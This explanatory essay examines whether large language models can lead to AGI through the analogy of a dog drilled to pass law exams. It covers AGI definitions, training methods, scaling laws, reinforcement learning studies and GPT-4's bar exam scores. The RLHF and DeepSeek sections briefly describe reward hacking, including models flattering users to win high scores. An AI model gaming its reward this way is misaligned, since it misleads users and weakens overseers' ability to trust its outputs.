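# Can large language models lead to artificial general intelligence? The argument from the dog trained to pass law exams

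## What do the claim and the dog analogy say?

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, trained to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Some researchers and executives expect that larger models and further training, which companies carry out largely for chatbot products, will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. A common reply is that this is like training a dog to pass law exams and expecting a lawyer. The comparison has no clear origin, so it has no canonical version. It contains two separate claims. The first, about evidence, is that passing a law exam does not show that the system can reason as a lawyer does. The second, about the path to AGI, is that more training of this kind will not lead to general intelligence.

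Some people who hold the expectation that the argument attacks mention lawyers specifically. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times that "professional-grade AGI" was close and that AI would fully automate most of the work of lawyers and accountants within 12 to 18 months. Mind Matters (2026), a site sceptical of such forecasts, quoted him in February 2026, so the period he gave ends in 2027.

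### From a language model to a chatbot

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses a very large collection of text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. The training program compares these probabilities with the piece that came next and adjusts the model's numbers to make that piece slightly more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The newsletter essay *Process vs. Product* describes the result as an intuitive sense for what word will come next. To write, the software picks a piece according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

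A model at this stage only continues text. Given a question about tenancy law, it may produce an answer or more questions of the same sort, since both patterns occur in its training text. Developers therefore add post-training, which uses examples, human ratings and automatically checked answers to train the model to respond to the text as a request. A chatbot is a post-trained model plus software that stores the conversation and sends it to the model at each turn, along with the company's standing instructions.

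In current usage, an agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a browser or a code runner. The software that supplies the tools, memory and instructions is called the harness, and it makes it harder to say how clever the model itself is. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate and people use them together. They concede that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

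Scaling means increasing a model's size, data and computing power in the expectation of better performance. Versions of the claim differ widely in how much they rely on scaling. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, separates three camps. On the scaling view, present designs may suffice with more computing power, more data and better training. The reasoning-model view keeps the same base design and adds long written chains of reasoning, which reinforcement learning (training by reward) improves. The world-model view holds that the base design must change, so that a system learns by simulating an environment and acting in it. Chang's position differs from all three. He thinks language models are necessary but insufficient, and wants a further layer above them that checks conclusions, records commitments and decides when to stop.

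The dog reply is a direct objection to the scaling view. How well it works against the reasoning-model view depends on whether rewarding good chains of reasoning counts as more of the same drill. People who hold the world-model view already accept the reply's conclusion about the path to general intelligence.

### Four definitions of AGI

Whether anything "leads to AGI" also depends on what AGI means. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. People have since used the term to mean very different things.

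The most abstract of the four definitions concerns intelligence as such. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions by psychologists, looked for what they had in common and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." ("Agent" here means anything that acts, whether animal, person or program.) Their formal version gives an agent π the score

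$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where μ runs over all computable environments, V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that reproduces that environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, that justifies these weights. For the present question the more important feature is that the scale has no pass mark. Legg and Hutter wanted to place humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots on one line, and nothing on that line marks where general intelligence begins.

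OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which plainly includes legal work. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it more vaguely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), AGI is less prominent in the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026.

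In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues object that an economic test leaves out abilities without a clear price, such as emotional intelligence, and that it seems to require deployment, which law or custom may block even when the system is capable. Their scheme, also from Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with levels. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms everyone. A system must reach the level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but physical tasks are optional. Above "Emerging", the scheme compares systems only with people who have the relevant skill, so it would judge English writing against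 literate, fluent adults. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have criticised the scheme for sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general", and propose five grades of breadth instead.

The most detailed definition comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and many colleagues, including both Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern neural network research, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models. They define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities ("versatility") and their depth ("proficiency"). To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. One standard version has sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues drop six physical or sensory ones,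 as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, and form ten machine abilities from the rest. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | from spelling to long documents | 6% | 10% |
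| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | new problems that habit alone will not solve | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information from experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluent, accurate recall without invention | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
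| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | quick performance of simple tasks | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against reading too much into the bottom row. The equal weights are one of many possible choices, and a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limits it in practice. They also say that they are describing human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and their measure leaves out the specialised know-how that employers pay for.

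*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that breadth in this scheme means covering many domains, which is different from coping with unfamiliar conditions within a domain. Burnell and colleagues think existing measures also lack solid comparisons with people. They want to give the same private tasks to machines and to a representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education, and report where each machine ranks among the adults on each of ten faculties.

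Whether GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, counts as AGI depends on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that year that it and its rivals were already AGI, because generality is the essential property and these models could discuss nearly any subject and attempt nearly any task. Morris and colleagues replied that generality without reliable performance is not enough. They rated ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 for paying users, as "Emerging AGI", not yet "Competent". Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 an AGI score of 27%. It fell far short of the OpenAI Charter's definition, which Morris and colleagues match to their "Exceptional" level. Legg and Hutter's measure would give it a score but would not classify it as AGI or not AGI.

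Forecasts also depend on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, cites a survey of AI researchers. The median date in the survey for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to install the machines, it was 2116, 69 years later. Definitions explain only part of the dispute, however, since Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions when they use the same definition.

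### The analogy as an argument

No dog can pass a law exam. The analogy is therefore a thought experiment, and nobody has ever observed the case it describes. It draws much of its appeal from things we know about dogs, for instance that they do not understand contracts, and these things are not automatically true of a language model. If the comparison is to prove anything, its premises must carry the weight. A fair reconstruction is this:

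1. Law exams license people because a person who passes can usually do related legal work.
2. That link between passing and working depends on how people arrive at their answers.
3. A dog drilled to give the right answers would have arrived at them differently.
4. So would a language model.
5. Therefore the pass is no evidence of legal reasoning.
6. And more drilling gives more passes, not a lawyer.

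Premise 1 is ordinary testing theory. According to Legg and Hutter, one mark of a good test is that it predicts something beyond the ability to answer its own questions, as intelligence tests predict later performance at school. Premise 2 gives the reason a law exam does this. The exam samples a few problems, and the examiners trust that whatever got a candidate through those will also get her through the problems clients bring her. A candidate who bought the answers in advance can also pass, but her pass is no evidence that she can solve other problems.

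The dog in premise 3 is an extreme version of that candidate. A trainer cannot tell a dog what the exam is for and can only reward selected behaviour with food. Legg and Hutter note that this method makes it hard to distinguish solving the task from learning what the task is, so results need careful interpretation. A dog that put its paw on the right answers might have learned only that certain shapes on paper precede a biscuit. Legg and Hutter assumed in 2007 that machines could not be relied on to understand instructions. Unlike the dog, a present-day chatbot takes instructions in English and can be asked for its reasons, although the reasons it gives may not reflect how it reached the answer.

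Most of the dispute is about premise 4. *Process vs. Product* supports it by saying that language models learn "the destination, not the journey", meaning that they see the finished text and not the work that led to it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a more general argument that the AI researcher François Chollet made in 2019. He argued that benchmarks measure skill, and that enough training data can give a system skill without any general reasoning.

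But the argument needs a stronger claim than that the model answers "differently" from us. A pocket calculator does sums differently from a schoolchild, yet its success on one page of sums is still excellent evidence about how it will do on the next. The conclusion in (5) follows only if the model's method differs from ours in a way that makes it fail on the related work. Whether it does is an empirical question that the dog analogy can't settle.

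The two DeepMind papers both define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. I doubt this rebuts the argument, for reasons found in the papers themselves.

 

Burnell and colleagues insist on private test items, because a system's reproducing solutions it has already seen is little evidence of general intelligence. A system that really can do all the tasks is an AGI, however it works. But an exam is useful only for predicting success at other tasks, and whether passing it is a reason to expect that success depends greatly on how the system works.

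The conclusion in (5) also has a strong form, that a pass is no evidence of reasoning, and a weak form, that it is only weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of people who can reason about law pass the exam, and 10% of those who cannot reason about it do too. A pass then multiplies the odds that a candidate can reason by nine. The drill guarantees that the imaginary dog passes whether or not it can reason, so the factor is one and the pass is no evidence. If the factor for a language model were two or three, a pass would be weak evidence, and "no evidence" would be an exaggeration.

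### Why the two claims can come apart

People who use the analogy tend to go straight from (5) to (6). But (6) follows only if drilling never builds the ability the exam is meant to detect, and (1) to (5) don't establish that.

The claim about evidence can be true even if the claim about the path is false. Suppose a student memorises last year's paper and passes because the same paper happens to come up again. Her pass is not evidence that she can reason about law, but she may still become a good lawyer after three more years of study, much of it reading and practice questions. Likewise, a model might pass because its training data contained close copies of the questions. That pass would be the wrong evidence to cite for general ability, even if further training on a much wider range of problems later produced that ability.

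The reverse case is equally coherent. A model might actually reason through a new legal problem, so that passing the exam shows roughly what it would show about a person, and the same kind of training might still fail to produce a general mind because something else is missing. The scores from Hendrycks and colleagues show what this could look like. The total more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the score for memory storage stayed at zero. A system with that profile could analyse a client's case on Monday and retain nothing of it on Tuesday unless somebody supplied the file again.

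One result in the same table fits poorly with the dog analogy. The score for on-the-spot reasoning, which Hendrycks and colleagues define by problems that learned habits alone cannot solve, rose from 0% to 7% out of a possible 10%. If that score is sound, further training produced more than rehearsed answers. The evidence is modest because it comes from only two models, and developers may have trained them for these tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest rephrasing the questions as a check.

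The analogy also conflates being a lawyer with having general intelligence. A machine that did all of a lawyer's desk work would refute the dog analogy, but it might be useless at most other things and so not be an AGI. Conversely, a system could score 100% on the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues with no professional legal training, much as a well-educated adult can be unfit to draft a will.

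## How is a language model trained, and is it like training a dog?

Dog trainers mostly use rewards. Developers of language models use rewards too, but only after a long first stage without them. How fair the dog analogy is depends largely on which stage gives a model its abilities.

### Pretraining

Researchers call the pieces of text that a model predicts tokens. During pretraining, a program adjusts the model to lower one number, the cross-entropy loss. For a single token the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the text. A probability of 1 costs nothing, one half costs 0.69, and one in a thousand costs 6.91. For a text of T tokens, the loss is the average:

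$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Take the sentence "A minor's contract is voidable", the usual American rule that a person under age may back out of most contracts. Suppose that each word is one token, and that a half-trained model, starting from "A", gives the next four words these invented probabilities:

| Next word | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| minor's | 0.001 | 6.91 |
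| contract | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| voidable | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| **Average** | | **2.60** |

Suppose also that in the last position the model gives "void" a probability of 0.40, more than it gives the right word, "voidable". In law, a void contract never had any effect, while a voidable one stands until the minor withdraws. The program now works out, for each of the model's billions of numbers, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the number a little in the direction that lowers it. After many sentences about contracts, the probability of "voidable" in this position might be 0.60. The loss for that word is then 0.51, and the average for the sentence falls to 2.43. The probabilities have moved because writers on contract law consistently use "voidable" in this context, not because anyone gave the model a rule about minors.

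Most of the loss in the table comes from "minor's", a word no one could have predicted from legal knowledge. *Process vs. Product* treats this as a serious weakness. The loss gives every word the same weight, so most of the training goes into matching tone and word choice. The essay cites a Microsoft researcher's remark that reasoning comes up only once in every twenty or thirty words.

But one word in thirty adds up to a lot if the text is long enough. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained a DeepMind model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. A thirtieth of that is about 47 billion tokens. At three words to four tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would take about 8,000 years to read all the training text. Web pages made up 55% of the text, books 30%, news 10%, computer code 4% and Wikipedia 1%.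 Law isn't a separate category, but the web, books and news contain plenty of it.

The training run also went over most of this text only about once. It got through three quarters of the book collection and a fifth of the news. Drill works the other way, by repeating a few items until they stick. (Famous texts are an exception, since many copies of them exist.)

### What more scale buys

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

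$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a writer can usually continue a sentence in more than one way, as the word "A" in the example shows. The middle term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited training text.

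Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 406.4 divided by about 4,870, or 0.083, and its text penalty is 410.7 divided by about 2,520, or 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, the penalties shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss is about 1.81. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so this improvement takes about a hundred times as much computation.

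A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the right next token a probability of about 14% on average (a geometric mean). With a hundred times the compute, the loss falls to 1.81 and the probability rises to 16%. A perfect predictor would reach 18%. Two percentage points is a small gain for that much compute, but it is averaged over every token, including the many that any decent model already predicts and the many that nobody could. The gain may lie largely in the few places where the right token depends on knowledge, such as the choice between "void" and "voidable", but the formula can't show whether it does.

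The scaling law predicts the average loss on text like the training text, for a given model size and amount of data. It has no term for exam marks or reasoning, so Hoffmann and colleagues had to test for those separately. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times the parameters and less training text. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic and professional subjects, more than 7% better than Gopher. Better prediction and better exam results went together in that case, but *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) cautions that loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks. Anyone who argues from the scaling law to AGI therefore needs a further premise about which abilities appear as the loss falls.

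The constants are also less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI re-estimated them in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) from the positions and colours of 240 dots in a published chart. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed, and that rounding had made the published constants less accurate. The original constants implied an ideal of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the new ones imply about 20, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla.

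| | Floor (E) | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

Under the new estimate, the same hundredfold increase in spending produces a smaller improvement and leaves less room for more. Both figures in the right-hand column are long extrapolations, because the models used to fit the estimates were far smaller.

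The practical advice has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes this to the two exponents being nearly equal, so the best ratio of text to parameters hardly changes as budgets grow. Developers often depart from that ratio on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, and that a smaller model trained on far more text is cheaper to run afterwards.

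### Examples, preferences and checked answers

Post-training usually starts with supervised examples, such as a tenant's question about a withheld deposit followed by a good answer. The program uses the same method as in pretraining, raising the probability of each token in the example answer. The model learns to reply in the same way by imitation, still without any reward.

Rewards come in with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a pipeline that converts people's preferences into a reward model and then optimises the language model against it. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit the reward model, a second network that gives every answer a number r, so that the numbers reproduce the raters' choices. The usual assumption is

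$$P(\text{raters prefer } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the predicted chance that raters choose A is 73%. The loss is again −ln p, which is 0.31 if they choose A and 1.31 if they choose B. Fitting the scores to many thousands of such pairs produces a model that can score new answers in place of the raters.

In the next step, which researchers call the policy update, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the program makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so without a restraint like this the language model may come to produce answers that score well but aren't good, such as ones that flatter the user. Researchers call this reward hacking.

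For some tasks no judge is necessary, because a program can check the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported the best-known case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a pretrained model, gave it no supervised examples of reasoning, and set it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The instructions told it to write out its reasoning first and then the answer. For each problem it wrote 16 attempts. A correct answer earned a reward, as did the required format, and the reasoning itself earned nothing. The program then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

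$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and, ignoring the format reward, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the right attempts and lowers it for the wrong ones, within set limits. Training ran for 10,400 rounds of 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each problem, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

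The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its attempts grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how to do so at this stage.

Because the reward didn't depend on the reasoning, the reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. There may also be a deeper problem, since *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only the final answer doesn't ensure that the written reasoning affects the answer or lets a reader verify it. A law examiner marking an essay, by contrast, gives credit for the argument.

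*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the released model, R1, which went through more stages. DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable worked examples, then ran reinforcement learning on checked answers, with a bonus for keeping to one language. A second round of supervised training used about 800,000 samples, including the best of the model's own answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning on both checked answers and preferences.

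For those preferences, DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, picked the better answer in each pair. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

### How people train dogs

Most dog training relies on operant conditioning, in which an animal repeats a behavior more often when something it wants follows, and less often when nothing it wants does. To teach a dog to sit, a trainer can wait until it sits or lure it into position by holding food above its nose. As soon as the dog's hindquarters touch the floor, the trainer clicks and then gives it the food.

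The click marks the moment the dog sits, because food that arrives three seconds late may reward it for standing up again. The click works because the trainer has already paired clicks with food. This is Pavlov's classical conditioning, which Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe in their survey as one of the roots of the study of associative learning.

Once the dog sits often, the trainer adds a cue. She says "sit" just before the dog sits, and from then on rewards only the sits that follow the word. The dog could already sit before it met her, but now it learns that sitting brings a reward only after the cue.

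Trainers use shaping to teach behaviour that a dog would never produce unprompted, such as closing a door. If the trainer rewarded only a closed door, the dog would never get a reward. So she first rewards a glance at the door, then a step towards it, then a touch of the nose, then a push, and finally only a push that shuts it. At each stage the dog varies its behaviour, and she rewards the variants nearest to the goal. The finished behaviour is new, although each step was a small change to something the dog already did.

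Dogs generalise unevenly. A dog that sits reliably in the kitchen may not do so in a park, so trainers repeat the exercise in many places and with different people. A dog may also respond to a cue the trainer didn't intend, such as a tilt of her head. The famous example of an animal doing this is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

John Pilley and Alliston Reid reported in *Border Collie Comprehends Object Names as Verbal Referents* (2011) that a border collie named Chaser had learned the names of 1,022 objects, mostly toys, through about three years of training. In tests, she fetched named objects from sets of 20 and got at least 18 right in each set.

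Chaser also did things that nobody had trained her to do. When Pilley and Reid combined a verb such as "paw" or "nose" with the name of an object, she performed that action on that object. When asked for a name she had never heard, she picked the one unfamiliar object from a group of familiar ones. So even a real dog goes somewhat beyond its lessons, unlike the dog in the analogy. But Chaser learned names one at a time, from a person who had the object at hand, and she could not have learned a name from a description of the object.

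### Where the comparison holds

Reinforcement learning on checked answers is structured much like operant conditioning. The model acts first, a reward follows, and the rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent, without anyone explaining what was good about it. The reward model used in training on human feedback partly resembles a clicker, because it is a quick substitute for the thing that matters and can fail to match it. The details differ, since a dog wants its biscuit, whereas the model's reward is a number that a program uses to adjust the model's weights. Still, critics who call this stage drill are describing it fairly well.

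Training a model on supervised examples is less like training a dog. Dogs can learn a little by watching, but trainers don't teach them by giving them a few thousand examples to imitate.

Pretraining has no counterpart in dog training. Evolution and puppyhood give a dog eyesight, balance and a close interest in people before its training begins, but they teach it no law, and it can't connect words like "minor" and "contract" with anything it knows. Before a language model receives its first reward, it has trained on more text about contracts than any lawyer could read, and it can already continue a sentence about them sensibly. This may or may not amount to understanding, but it means that the rewards build on an ability with legal language that the dog lacks.

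A closer analogy would be a person who spends years reading in a law library without a teacher and then drills for the exam. That person might still be a bad lawyer, because the library's judgments and textbooks don't include the conversation in which a frightened client leaves out the important fact.

*Process vs. Product* makes a similar complaint, that models see only finished text. It dates from the time of GPT-4, before reinforcement learning on checked answers became central to reasoning models. That method partly answers the complaint, because the model produces its own false starts and corrections and is rewarded for those that end well. The essay already described the remaining difficulty. This kind of practice needs a way to tell good results from bad, and it often gives the model feedback only once per task, whereas pretraining gives feedback on every word. A program can check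 a sum more easily than an opinion on whether to settle a case, so most of the rewarded practice happens outside law.

### Does reward add ability or bring it out?

A trainer can reward a dog only for what it does. Reinforcement learning on checked answers has the same limit, as the formula above shows. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the problem has no effect on the model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether this stage gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably.

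Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but it has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Testing with a high k can therefore detect abilities that a model has but seldom uses.

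With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning clearly outperformed the models they started from. As the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual problems. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9% at 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The training made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but left them unable to solve a few that the starting models could.

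Lucky guesses could account for some correct AIME answers, since the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 256 random guesses would hit the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved. For 5 of the 6 AIME problems they could judge, the starting model had produced at least one sound solution. The programming results also suggest that the model wasn't just guessing, because a solution must pass a set of tests, which a guess will hardly ever do.

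The finding needs two qualifications. A client can't rely on a lawyer who finds the right answer once in 256 attempts, so making a rare success reliable is a large part of what training is for. Also, the experiments tested open models of moderate size after fairly short training, and did not settle whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result.

*ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues, appeared a month later and claimed that it does. They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider mix of tasks, with controls to keep it from settling into a few habits. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model did not solve, however many attempts the starting model was given.

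Cai and colleagues got a similar result with a different method. From the problems that a model had failed 256 times in a row, or had solved only after many attempts, they chose 20 near the limit of its ability. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these before starting reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it fell by 0.5 points.

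Shaping solves the same kind of problem in a similar way, by bringing the target close enough for some attempts to succeed and then rewarding those. However, the new element came from a teacher, so the result doesn't show that reward alone would have produced it. The result also fits tests by Yue and colleagues, in which a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions solved problems that its starting model could not.

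In the newest study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) say it is still open whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning abilities, with *ProRL* and Yue and colleagues on opposite sides. They had a small model write solutions to 120 AIME problems. Wherever its most probable next token differed from that of its reinforcement-trained version, they used the trained version's token. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, raised the original model's success rate at one attempt from 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained version scored 19.3%, so the replacements recovered about 90% of the gain.

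The trained model always began with "Alright", and forcing the untrained one to begin with that word, without any other help, recovered 35% of the gain. The word seems to have acted as a cue, since a single word can hardly have taught the model any mathematics.

The rest of the gain was harder to reproduce. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before it checked a step, but the untrained model's success rate fell by more than half when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" into its work by a fixed rule. So reinforcement learning had taught the model something about when to stop and check that a list of words to use more often could not replace.

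At 256 attempts, the trained and untrained models both scored about 61%, consistent with the findings of Yue and colleagues. Combining the two models raised the score to 67.5%, significantly higher than the trained model's, though the lead over the untrained model might be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not prove that reinforcement learning creates lines of reasoning the untrained model lacked.

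On balance, the published tests support Yue and colleagues' conclusion about ordinary reinforcement learning at modest scale, but they also suggest that longer training or outside help can go further. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the leading commercial models because the companies generally don't release the versions from before post-training.

Both answers are a problem for the dog analogy. If Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning does for a model roughly what a trainer does for a dog that already sits now and then, but the model's ability to solve the problems came from pretraining, which no dog goes through. If *ProRL* is right, enough well-chosen practice can produce new abilities, and (6), the step from "more drilling" to "not a lawyer", is much weaker.

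The result from Yue and colleagues is more worrying for people who expect AGI from reasoning models in particular. They argue that more reinforcement learning of the usual kind would make a model more consistent without widening the range of problems it can solve, and that widening that range would require more pretraining, a better teacher or a different kind of practice.

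## How well do language models do in law exams?

The dog analogy assumes that language models pass law exams. GPT-4 first passed a full American bar exam in 2023. However, its widely reported ranking among human candidates was too high, and its written answers were much weaker than its multiple-choice ones.

### The Uniform Bar Exam

Nearly all American states require law graduates to pass a bar exam before they can practise. Many use the Uniform Bar Exam, which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes. It takes 12 hours over two days and has three parts, which Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, describe as follows:

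| Part | Task | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 |
| Multistate Essay Examination | 6 essay questions | 3 hours | 120 |
| Multistate Performance Test | 2 practical writing tasks | 3 hours | 80 |

A typical multiple-choice question consists of a short scenario and four possible answers, and candidates have under two minutes to pick one. They have half an hour for each essay. In the performance test, they receive the legal materials and write the kind of document a junior lawyer might produce. One task in July 2022 was a memo on a family law matter that involved deciding which state's law applied.

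The pass mark is 270 out of 400 in most states that use the exam, and 266 in a few, including New York. Candidates generally don't need a minimum score in any one part, so a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. About one in five candidates fails on the first attempt, after at least seven years of higher education.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), Michael Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz gave the multiple-choice part of the bar exam to GPT-3.5, a predecessor of GPT-4. It scored 50.3% with the best combination of prompt and settings, and its average scores were between 42% and 46%. Guessing would earn 25%, and human candidates average about 68%. Bommarito and Katz predicted that a model might pass this part within 18 months.

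GPT-4 passed the Uniform Bar Exam in March 2023. Katz and colleagues gave an early version of it the whole exam, and it answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. It beat the human average in five of the seven subjects, most clearly in evidence (85.2% against 65%), but scored below it in constitutional law and torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Its knowledge was very uneven despite the good overall score. When asked to rank the four answers to each question, it put the right one last about 15% of the time in torts, compared with 0.2% in contracts.

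GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the essays and performance tasks. Katz and colleagues put its total score at about 297. OpenAI reported 298, which is 28 points above the usual pass mark, with 158 from multiple choice and 140 from the written parts.

### The 90th percentile

OpenAI also claimed that this score put GPT-4 in the top 10% of candidates. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found no source for that ranking in OpenAI's technical report, and the NCBE publishes no percentiles for the exam. OpenAI most likely based the ranking on a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

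Most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July. The median on the February chart was about 264 points, compared with 282 in July. GPT-4's score was only at the 68th percentile on a July chart, and many July candidates are also retaking the exam.

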